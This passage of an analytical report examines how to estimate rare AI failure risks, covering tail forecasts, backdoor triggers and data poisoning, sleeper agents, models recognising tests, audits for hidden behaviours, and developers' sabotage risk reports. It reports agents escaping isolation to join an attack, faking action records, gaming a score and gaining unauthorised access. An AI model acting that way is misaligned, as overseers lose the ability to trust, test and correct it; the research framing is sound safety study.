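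A game in which a model has to keep a password secret shows how a small test can miss the strongest attacks. These make up only 0.32% of the prompts, so a test with 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none. A line fitted to the scores of weaker attacks gives no information about the strongest ones.

They designed the game to produce this failure, but the forecast also failed on real prompts. They took messages marked as toxic in a public collection of chats and forecast the highest probability, for any one message, that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60. They chose this example for its large error, but the forecast covered only about eight times as many prompts as the test.

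The test scores don't put a useful limit on this error. A kind of query that doesn't appear among m test queries could still make up to 3/m of all queries, at 95% confidence. If the model always fails on that kind, the failure probability could be as high as 3/m, the same limit that the rule of three gives from counting passes and failures. The line improves on that limit only if the unseen queries resemble the tested ones.

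Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model until its highest scores follow the line. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about sixty. They warn that a model might lower its score without becoming safer, for instance by revealing the password later in its reply, where doing so doesn't affect the score. When they checked for this in larger models, the original model had leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 replies, and the retrained one in none.

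### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote about 100,000 queries for each substance. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two Anthropic models, each with and without safety training. To reduce computation, they measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed sentence per substance, so most probabilities were tiny.

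The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a lognormal distribution to −ln p for all the test queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the lognormal fit. Underestimating less often is an advantage in a safety case, and the noise that Schwarzer and Niekum describe may explain part of this advantage.

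The errors were much smaller in two other experiments. When Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted the useful ones, the average error was 0.17 powers of ten. In multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist shutdown, the average error was 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the lognormal fit. But the probabilities in these experiments were much higher, which limits how large the errors can be. For example, two probabilities above 50% can't differ by more than 0.3 powers of ten.

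None of the experiments extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues think this requires "only slightly more extrapolation" on their plot, but a small bend in the tail could cause a much larger error over that range.

### From a forecast to a mean

Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates for their forecasts to future work. A safety case needs these estimates for the same reason that Rasmussen's medians needed converting to means. Suppose the forecast is a median and its errors are lognormal, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. Then σ, the standard deviation of the natural log, is ln 10, or about 2.3, and the mean is e^(σ²/2), or about 14, times the forecast. A forecast of 1 in a million therefore becomes a mean of about 1 in 70,000.

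This overcorrects slightly because the forecast is somewhat above the median. If the truth is higher than the forecast only 34% of the time, the forecast sits at the 66th percentile of the possible values. With the same spread, the forecast is 2.6 times the median, and the mean is 5.5 times the forecast.

A more serious problem is that the errors don't look lognormal. If 72% of them are at most one power of ten, those errors contribute at most 0.72 to the average of 1.7. The other 28% must then average at least

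(1.7 − 0.72)/0.28 = 3.5

powers of ten. If the errors followed a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, with 72% of them within one power of ten, the average would be only about 0.74. So the errors of this tail forecast have a heavy tail of their own.

The calculation assumes that both figures cover the same forecasts, which the paper doesn't confirm. They appear in the same paragraph, and the appendix gives an average error of 1.67 over all test sizes, but it doesn't break down the 72% by test size. If the 72% applied only to the largest tests, with 1,000 queries, the matching average error would be about 1.3, and the misses would still average at least 2.2 powers of ten.

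With errors like these, the factor of 14 could be far too small. If misses are underestimates about as often as forecasts in general are, one forecast in ten is badly low. If that one is too low by 3.5 powers of ten and the other nine are exact, the mean true probability is more than 300 times the forecast, provided the forecast is small enough that the true probability stays below 1. A developer who wants to use such a forecast therefore needs to know how large the worst underestimates are, which neither the average error nor the 72% shows.

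### Measuring rare answers to a known query

The line can be no more accurate than the elicitation probabilities it goes through, and small probabilities take many samples to measure. If the probability of a harmful answer is 1 in 10,000, then 500 samples have a 95% chance of containing none.

Angell and colleagues get an estimate from those 500 samples by importance sampling. They make an altered copy of the model by shifting its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers. They sample from the copy and correct for the alteration afterwards. If P(x) is the probability of answer x from the original model and Q(x) its probability from the copy, the estimate is the average over the samples of

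h(x) × P(x)/Q(x)

where h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. A harmful answer that is 10,000 times as likely from the copy counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average because the copy produces x with probability Q(x), which cancels the Q(x) underneath.

This method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling for the same accuracy. But Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 plain samples, which can't confirm a probability far below 1 in 10,000. The estimate will also usually be too low if the original has a way of failing that the copy rarely shows. Another model judges which answers are harmful, and it can be wrong.

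*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) avoids sampling error by adding up exact probabilities. The possible answers to a query form a tree that branches at every token, and the model gives the probability of each branch. A program searches for branches that lead to forbidden phrases and adds their probabilities. Any branches it misses could only increase the total, so the sum is a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer, provided the list of phrases correctly defines harm.

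In one experiment with a small Llama model, a budget of 1,000 tokens gave a lower bound of 4×10⁻⁷ on the probability of a harmful answer to one query. Plain sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers, which gave a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.05. Together, the two results leave a range of about five powers of ten. The lower bound could refute a developer's claim that the probability is 10⁻⁸, but it cannot support a claim of safety, which needs an upper bound.

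Both methods need access to the inside of the model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RARETRAP, a method that needs only the model's answers. It works in stages, starting with 1,000 random prompts and keeping the 10% that come closest to causing the failure. It then varies these to make new prompts, keeps the closest 10% again, and continues until enough prompts cause the failure. It estimates the probability of failure by multiplying the fractions kept at each stage.

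For the commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.6, the failure was an answer at least 20,000 tokens long. The first stage kept prompts whose answers had at least 878 tokens, and the next two raised the threshold to 1,719 and 8,118. Among the last set of prompts, 33.5% reached 20,000, so the estimate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 3.35×10⁻⁴

This estimate took 3,700 queries. The same number of plain queries would have produced one such answer on average, too few for a useful estimate. The estimate for GPT-5.4 was 1.3%. Eshra and colleagues tested only overlong and repetitive answers, and they claim accuracy only in the range where plain sampling could confirm their results.

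### The cost of an underestimate

For probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, even comparing two methods is difficult. Some of them often return an estimate of zero, and the usual penalties for error are then either infinite or undefined. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a penalty that stays finite. For an estimate p of a true probability q, it is the integral from q to p of

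(t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α)

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite at zero, and α sets how much larger the penalty is for an underestimate than for an overestimate. With α = 1.5 and a negligible ε, estimates ten times too high and ten times too low receive the same penalty. With α = 2, the penalty for the low estimate is nearly five times as large, and for errors of a factor of 1,000 it is about 170 times as large.

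Parulekar and Liu compared methods on three very small models, for which Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton had already found the true probabilities by running more than four billion random inputs. Parulekar and Liu's method, which also works in stages, generally did better than an older one when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. The older method tended to overestimate, and it did better when underestimates were penalized more.

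The choice of α also affects what an assessor should report. When Parulekar and Liu average the penalty over many events, they multiply it by q^(α − 2) so that rarer events don't count for less. An assessor who is unsure of q then minimises the expected penalty by reporting the average of q^(α − 1) divided by the average of q^(α − 2). With α = 2, this is the mean failure probability. With α = 1.5 and a lognormal belief, it is the median. If the standard deviation is a factor of ten, the mean is 14 times the median. A method that scores well on the symmetric penalty may therefore be good at estimating the median, which a safety case shouldn't use.

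### Which queries will arrive

All these methods reduce sampling error, which comes from testing too few queries or collecting too few answers to each, but not uncertainty about which queries people will send.

The exact wording of a query can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to trick the model under test. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most dangerous rewording. They also successfully predicted the worst cases among unseen queries, but because they had split the reworded requests at random, most of the unseen queries were rewordings of requests already in the test.

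Eshra and colleagues found that their estimates also depended on their random prompts, which they generate with the help of a second model. Changing that model changed the estimated probability by up to a factor of 100. They describe their results as controlled reference measures, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence".

Past conversations are the most direct evidence of what users will ask. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI replay real conversations with an earlier model up to a user's message, then let the new model write the next reply (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). They count how often the new model misbehaves and compare the count with what happens after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents this as an addition to targeted tests. The method may also help if models behave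 differently under test, since the conversations are real.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 covered the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The worst error was for replies in which the model used the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the cause of the errors, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the test environment, such as tools that worked differently. They then compared replays of old and new conversations to measure the effect of the change in queries. The test environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched the real one perfectly, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of only about 2.5.

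This is good evidence that queries change little between releases a few months apart, at least for fairly common misbehaviour. It is less useful for rare catastrophes, because a failure that happens once in ten million conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in a simulation of a million. The replayed conversations also excluded business customers, API traffic and anything with an attached file. Williams and colleagues say their forecasts hold only for the traffic they sampled and shouldn't be taken as evidence about sudden changes in what models can do.

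Checking that new queries look like the old ones doesn't solve this. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, given enough queries, two sets of them can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their highest risk scores. This is possible because a rare kind of query can determine the highest score while barely affecting the overall comparison.

Deliberate misuse makes the problem worse, because people who find a wording that works can repeat and share it. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to ordinary queries with a probability of 10⁻⁷, and to one unusual kind of query with a probability of 1%. If that kind makes up one query in a million, the failure probability is 1.1×10⁻⁷ per query, or 110 harmful answers in a billion queries. If somebody publishes the wording and its share rises to one in 10,000, there will be 1,100 harmful answers. An assessor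 who thinks this rise has a 10% chance of happening should expect 209 on average, although neither outcome is close to that number. Further tests on the old mix of queries would measure the 1% more precisely but wouldn't change the 10% estimate.

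## Hidden triggers and concealed goals: failures that testing may never show

Testers can extrapolate from queries that come close to causing harm, but some failures give no such warning. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small language model trained to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In some training examples, an attacker puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changes the answer to agree with the user. The trained model then accepts nearly every wrong suggestion that follows the phrase. Without the phrase, it answers correctly about 88% of the time, the same as it would have without the attack.

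Researchers call the phrase a trigger and the behaviour it sets off a backdoor. A backdoor is either present or absent, so it isn't an extreme case of the model's ordinary mistakes. A tester who doesn't know the trigger has to guess it. If the trigger is three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 1.25×10¹⁴ possibilities, and a million random guesses have a 1 in 125 million chance of including the right one.

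A concealed goal could be as hard to find as a hidden trigger. A model might pursue something its developers don't want, but only when it judges that nobody is testing it. Both are hidden failure modes, which ordinary tests would not reveal even if present.

### A million clean tests

Suppose an assessor gives a 1% chance that a model has a hidden failure mode and, if it does, a 10% chance that the trigger turns up during deployment. The mean failure probability is 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000 per deployment. The developer then runs a million tests, none containing the trigger, and sees no failures. A model with the hidden mode would have passed the same tests, so the risk from it is still 1 in 1,000. The rule of three puts the failure probability below 3 in a million, but only for queries like those tested, which don't include the trigger.

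Let h be the probability that the mode exists and d the detection power, which is the chance that the tests would expose the mode if it existed. After a clean result, the probability that it exists is

h(1 − d)/(1 − hd)

The numerator is the chance that the mode exists and the tests miss it, and the denominator is the total chance of a clean result. With h = 1% and d = 90%, the fraction is 0.001/0.991, or about 0.1%. One clean round of tests with 90% power cuts the risk to about 1 in 10,000 per deployment, which the million tests could not do.

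Running more tests helps only if it increases the detection power d. If a share q of the test queries contains the trigger, n random tests have a detection power of 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If one query in a million contains the trigger, a million tests have a 63% chance of detecting it. For the three-word phrase, the chance is practically zero. Clean tests could therefore raise the Sizewell assessors' belief that the software was fault-free, but they can't do the same here.

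A second round of tests with 90% power would lower the 0.1% to 0.01% if its misses were independent of the first round's. But 90% might instead mean that the tests expose nine out of ten kinds of hidden mode and can never expose the tenth. Repeating them would then not help, and the remaining 1 in 10,000 would be the risk floor, the part of the estimate that further clean tests can't lower.

### Backdoors that nobody can find by testing

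A hostile trainer can reduce the detection power almost to zero. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a program for approving loans. The company can build in a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The program changes its decision when small details of an application, such as the last digits of the amount, contain a valid signature. The company can then sell applicants the changes to their applications that guarantee a loan.

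They prove that nobody without the key can, with any feasible amount of computing, find even one application on which the altered program and the original differ. The proof assumes only that nobody can forge the signatures. For two simple types of neural network, they prove that even a bank with the whole program and its training data can't tell whether the program has a backdoor, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. To plant this kind of backdoor, the trainer follows the agreed method and tampers only with its random numbers. They conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk of a backdoor.

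An attacker who can only add bad examples to the training data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers triggers that follow a general rule, such as a writing style, which the model learns from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and recover any rule the model can learn. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attack fails too. In experiments on four language models, attacker and defender both succeeded on an easy rule, and both did no better than chance on a cryptographically hard one.

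However, the defender needs examples that contain the trigger, and a developer usually has none before release. Access to the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) doesn't supply them. Kaneko's result is therefore more useful for repairing a model after an incident than for lowering the 1% beforehand.

### Planting a backdoor and finding it again

Planting a backdoor takes surprisingly few documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added documents to the training data in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. With 250 of these documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger, but 100 weren't enough. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For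 the largest model, that share would have been about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Gibberish is simple to teach, and 13 billion parameters is small compared with the leading models, so the figure of 250 may not apply to more dangerous backdoors. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened a different backdoor, one that made the model switch to German. Still, a developer can't justify a low h just by pointing to the large amount of clean data.

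Safety training may not remove a backdoor either. In the 2024 "Sleeper Agents" experiments, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave harmfully in response to ordinary-looking details, such as the current year in the prompt (*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, 2026). *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports that the backdoors survived standard safety training, including training on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. Because the researchers planted these backdoors, the experiments are evidence about how well backdoors last but not about how often they exist.

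Later work has looked for triggers inside the model. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produces a ranked list of suspicious prompts. For a public copy of a sleeper agent whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, the list began with phrases such as "you are now deployed". For a model whose trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the list pointed to role-play as an archaic character. None of the suggested prompts set off either backdoor, but such hints leave a tester with far fewer phrases to try. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* proposes reading the trigger from the weights.

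In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often an audit finds a deliberately hidden behaviour. They trained 56 models to have one of 14 behaviours each, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess it. An AI agent then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of audits. This rose to 58.0% with the best extra tool, which had a second model write varied openings for the target to continue. With the same tool, the rate was 86.6% for the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from demonstrations.

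The table applies these rates to the example, with a 1% chance that the mode exists and a 10% chance of meeting the trigger.

| Audit | Detection power | Chance the mode exists after a clean audit | Risk per deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chat only | 35.5% | 0.65% | 1 in 1,500 |
| Best tool, all models | 58.0% | 0.42% | 1 in 2,400 |
| Best tool, easiest models | 86.6% | 0.14% | 1 in 7,400 |

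These rates probably overstate that agent's ability to detect hidden behaviours. It had to submit ten guesses about every model, so it would also have submitted ten about a model with nothing to hide. A safety case needs an auditor that can report finding nothing, and raising fewer false alarms would mean missing more real behaviours. However, the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by late 2026, and a stronger one might find more.

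Repeating an audit helps less than you would expect from its average success rate. Using chat alone, the agent found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. If a hidden mode is equally likely to be as easy to find as the first or as hard as the second, one audit has a 60% chance of finding it. If that chance were independent for each audit, five audits would all miss the mode 1% of the time. Here they would all miss it 11% of the time, because most of the misses occur when the mode is the hard kind, which every audit is likely to miss.

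### Models that recognise a test

Tests are also less likely to detect a failure if the model can tell that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Depending on the model, a random test transcript was ranked as more test-like than a random real one 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity also distinguished test prompts from real ones in all six models it studied.

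A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted, or may not change its behaviour when it does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. But the paper also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

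A cautious model could conceal a goal even if it recognises tests imperfectly. Suppose it judges how real each conversation looks, and its scores for tests and for real use follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give the 89% above. If it misbehaves only when a conversation looks more real than 9,999 out of 10,000 tests, it would misbehave in about 2.4% of real conversations, yet a thousand tests would have a 90% chance of showing no misbehaviour. The bell curves and the rule are assumptions, but the example shows why a developer can't treat 89% recognition as an 11% chance of catching the model in each test. Monitoring after release could be a defence, because it would soon find misbehaviour that common.

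### Attackers who choose the input

The example gave a 10% chance that the trigger turns up in deployment. A billion random phrases would have only a 1 in 125,000 chance of including the three-word trigger, but an attacker who knows the phrase can type it on the first attempt. The chance of meeting the trigger then depends on whether someone who knows the phrase has access to the model and a reason to use the phrase, and hardly at all on the number of ordinary queries.

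For the same reason, a failure probability measured on ordinary queries can be accurate and still irrelevant to an attack. Goldwasser and colleagues' loan program makes almost no extra mistakes on ordinary applications, yet the company can change its decision on any application. If triggers follow a general rule, blocking one after it has been used doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can produce a new one each time, as Kaneko points out.

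### Copies that fail together

In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on hacking exercises, many of them accidentally impossible. It meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate through a message board, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) looks at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90% of them quickly joined the attack.

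If each of the 533 agents had joined independently with 1% probability, about five would have taken part. But about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one unreleased model and were reading the same messages, so their behaviour is much closer to one trial than to 533. Agents usually found the board while looking for a way to cheat on an impossible exercise, so we can't conclude that 90% of all copies would have joined.

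Testing a single agent a million times would not have shown how it behaves when hundreds of others are asking for help with an attack. But a test with the right conditions could have shown part of the problem, because OpenAI later disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.

Shared failures also weaken the usual defence of having one model check another, because copies with the same blind spot can all miss the same attack, much as four engineering reviews missed the same mistake in the collider's magnets. METR faced this problem when its investigators had too much material to read and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. They also found that agents had faked part of the record of their actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The fakes they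 found were small experiments, but any count of clean tests depends on the records being genuine.

### Catastrophes off the curve

The physicist Didier Sornette calls extreme events "dragon kings" when they lie off the curve fitted to smaller events because a different mechanism produces them. One of his examples is Paris, which is much larger than you would predict from the sizes of other French cities. The message board was arguably such a mechanism, since it turned many separate attempts to cheat into one large attack.

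Suppose the damage from accidents follows a power law, so the chance that an accident does more than x times the smallest damage is 1/x². Among 1,000 accidents, the worst would typically do about 40 times the smallest damage, and there is a 0.1% chance that any would exceed 1,000 times. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that a second mechanism exists and, if it does, a 10% chance that it causes damage that large over the same period. This adds another 0.1%, so the power law alone gives half the total risk. If such an accident did happen, the power law and the second mechanism would be about equally likely explanations.

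An assessor could raise the estimate by making the tail fatter. Replacing 1/x² with 1/x^1.5, for example, would raise the 0.1% to about 3%, far more than the second mechanism adds. A different adjustment might have added far too little. Data on small accidents can help to choose the exponent, but they contain no information about a mechanism that didn't contribute to those accidents. Layering errors, as in the bell-curve case, has the same limitation, because each layer stretches a distribution of ordinary outcomes.

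Widening a tail can also add risk to an estimate where failure is impossible. Suppose an AI agent makes payments that average $2,000 with a standard deviation of $1,000, and the bank rejects anything above $10,000. A normal distribution puts the limit eight standard deviations above the average, where the probability is about 6×10⁻¹⁶ per payment. If the assessor allows a 5% chance that the true standard deviation is four times as large, the estimate rises to about 1 in 900. Yet no payment above $10,000 can go through while the bank's check works. The risk is that the check fails, and the spread of ordinary payments can't be used to estimate how likely that is.

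### A separate term for each hidden mode

It is better to leave the ordinary tail unchanged and add a term for each hidden mode. Each term multiplies the chance that the mode exists after testing by the chance that deployment triggers it, much like the second part of the argument-failure formula. The figures here are invented.

| Source of failure | Chance it exists before testing | Detection power | Chance deployment sets it off | Risk per deployment |
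|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes | | | | 0.0001 |
| Secret phrase | 1% | 0% | 10% | 0.0010 |
| Concealed goal | 2% | 60% | 50% | 0.0040 |

The total is about 1 in 200. Running twice as many ordinary tests might halve the first term, but would lower the total by only 1%. Raising the detection power for the concealed goal from 60% to 80% would lower the total by about 40%. Listing the terms helps a developer decide what to work on, even if the figures are rough.

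The list can include only failure modes that somebody has thought of. An assessor can add a term for all the others, but can't measure how well a test would detect an unknown failure. The reviewers of Rasmussen's reactor study faced the same difficulty.

### Bounds over every plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that avoids averaging over theories. This program checks each action an AI system is about to take and blocks it if harm is too likely under any theory that is still plausible given the evidence.

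To decide which theories are plausible, the guardrail ranks them by their probability given the evidence. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior probability, the probability that the true theory never drops off the list is at least 1 − δ. As long as the true theory is on the list, the true probability of harm is no higher than the highest probability of harm under any listed theory.

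The proof uses the fact that the inverse of the true theory's probability never rises on average as evidence comes in. The same is true of a gambler's money in a fair game, where the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying a stake by 20. Likewise, there is at most a 5% chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below a twentieth of its prior.

In the example, the theory that the hidden mode exists has a prior of 1%. With δ = 5%, α has to be just under 0.0005. After a million tests that never include the trigger, the theory still has a probability of 1%, so it stays on the list. Under that theory, deployment has a 10% chance of failure, so the bound is 10%, a hundred times the mean of 0.1%.

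A guardrail that checks individual queries has a harder task, because the true theory has to specify the actual trigger. If the 1% is spread evenly over 1.25×10¹⁴ phrases, each phrase has a prior of 8×10⁻¹⁷, and α has to be below 4×10⁻¹⁸. The list then includes a separate theory for every three-word phrase that hasn't appeared in a test. The guardrail would have to block almost any new sentence, because some theory on the list predicts that sentence will cause a failure.

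Bengio and colleagues saw the same kind of overcaution in a much simpler experiment. An agent chose among ten actions, any of which could cause an explosion if its reward was too high, and the guardrail used up to 1,024 theories. With α near zero, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and the agent earned little reward. Explosions were frequent with α near 1 because the guardrail rarely blocked anything. Intermediate values of α did about as well as averaging over the theories. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, along with the enormous amount of computation that realistic theories would need.

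They also consider two theories that make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate. In one, the data show whether harm occurred, and in the other they show only whether somebody recorded it. Accurate data cannot distinguish the two, but a cautious guardrail keeps both under consideration and can try to block the first attempt to tamper with the records.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to bound something closer to the 1% itself. They propose an AI system that only predicts, and whose training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions. They prove that the chance of training a dangerous predictor is at most

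C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones that fit the data equally well. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were 10⁻¹² and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

Nobody has measured either number. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. If harm requires twelve misjudgements, each with an independent 10% chance, R is 10⁻¹². But if one trait of the predictor produces all twelve, R could be as large as the chance that the predictor has that trait. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues reply that the harmful pattern is rare whatever produces it, but this is the assumption an assessor would most want to check. The argument for a small C is that nothing in training favours dangerous predictors. Deliberately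 poisoned data would change that, but the paper excludes such data, along with misuse and groups of interacting predictors.

### What could justify the 1%?

Audits of other models are one possible source of evidence. If audits with detection power d find no hidden mode in n independently developed models, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/(nd) on the share of models that have one. Supporting a limit of 1% would take about 520 models with clean audits at a power of 58% and about 840 at 35.5%, and no number would be enough if the audits had no power. Few models are developed that independently, because developers train on much of the same data with similar methods.

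For planted backdoors, an assessor can break the probability into steps, as Rasmussen's team did for reactors. Suppose there is a 20% chance that somebody tries to poison the training data, a 50% chance that enough poisoned documents get through, a 50% chance that the backdoor survives later training, and a 20% chance that the developer's checks on the data and weights miss it. Multiplying these gives 1%. Each figure is a guess, but evidence can improve some of them. Souly and colleagues' results are evidence about the second and third, and better records of where the data came from would be evidence about the first two. If the 1% already includes the developer's checks, the assessor must not count them again in the detection power.

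The probability of a concealed goal is harder to estimate because nobody has a comparable list of steps with known probabilities. Experiments that plant such goals can measure how well an audit finds them but not how often training produces them. An assessor may be able to defend only a range for h, such as 0.1% to 10%. If a deployment has a 10% chance of meeting the trigger, the risk before any useful test is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 per deployment.

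The range still determines how good the tests have to be. To bring the risk down to 1 in 100,000 per deployment, a clean audit needs about 99% detection power if h is 1%, and 99.9% if h is 10%. The best tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments averaged 58%.

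## AI developers' risk reports: verbal estimates and outside reviews

AI developers can't yet calculate probabilities like these for their own models, so they mostly describe the risk in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk that the company's models might commit sabotage "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026, Anthropic rated a similar risk "low". Readers can't tell from these phrases whether the probability had doubled or risen a hundredfold.

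Bowman and colleagues use "sabotage" to mean actions that a model takes on its own, against its developers' intentions, and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They avoided the term "safety case" because it might imply that they had shown the risk to be below a limit set in advance. They only estimated the risk and had no limit to compare the rating with.

### What the ratings refer to

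Anthropic's *Risk Report* for February 2026 covers four dangers. The company rated both sabotage and the risk of its models helping someone make a known type of chemical or biological weapon "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from new types of weapon "low", with substantial uncertainty, and the risk from automated research, which could advance technology faster than societies can adapt, "very low". The summary containing these ratings gives no probabilities and does not specify a unit, such as per year or per deployment.

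Anthropic considers both the risk it adds to what other developers already cause and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. These can differ greatly. If a rival's model would give the same dangerous advice, Anthropic's model adds little risk, but its advice still counts in full toward the second measure.

Anthropic does give a number in a footnote, where it prioritizes sabotage that could raise the chance of a global catastrophe by half or more. Suppose that chance is 2%, and such sabotage would add one percentage point. If the sabotage has a probability of 1 in 1,000, it adds 1 in 100,000 to the chance of a catastrophe. "Very low" could describe either the probability of sabotage or the added chance of a catastrophe.

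Even the difference between "low" and "very low" is unclear. Anthropic's table rates three of the four risks "very low", but the text below it calls all four "low". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) calls the sabotage risk low in its summary and very low in its conclusions.

### METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with the rating in the 2025 trial but listed nine minor and three significant issues. An earlier draft of its review had listed 17 minor and six significant issues, many of which Anthropic had since addressed.

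METR asked Anthropic whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, because a model under such pressure might learn to hide bad intentions from anyone reading it. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible, then looked again and found that it might not have been. It revised parts of the report but did not change the rating. METR also complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence were wrong.

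In February 2026, Anthropic published its *Sabotage Risk Report* for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed in March that the risk was "very low but not negligible", although it considered several supporting claims weak. It was particularly concerned that the model might have recognised some of the tests. METR said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

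The value of those weeks as evidence depends on how quickly sabotage would become visible. Suppose there was a 1% chance that the model was prone to serious sabotage, and that such a model had a 50% chance of causing a visible incident within those weeks. Seeing no incident then lowers the 1% to about 0.5%. But a model that slightly weakened safety research, or planted a backdoor for a later model to use, might have only a 2% chance of being noticed so soon, so the 1% would hardly change. Such evidence also arrives too late to inform the decision to release the model.

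In March, neither Anthropic nor METR knew that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system during a security test in January 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the incident, which the company discovered only in August. METR's remark was still accurate because it was about public use, but the absence of known incidents was weaker evidence than it had seemed.

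METR was more critical of the section on automated research. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the section didn't adequately support its rating. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. It also pointed out that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it completely.

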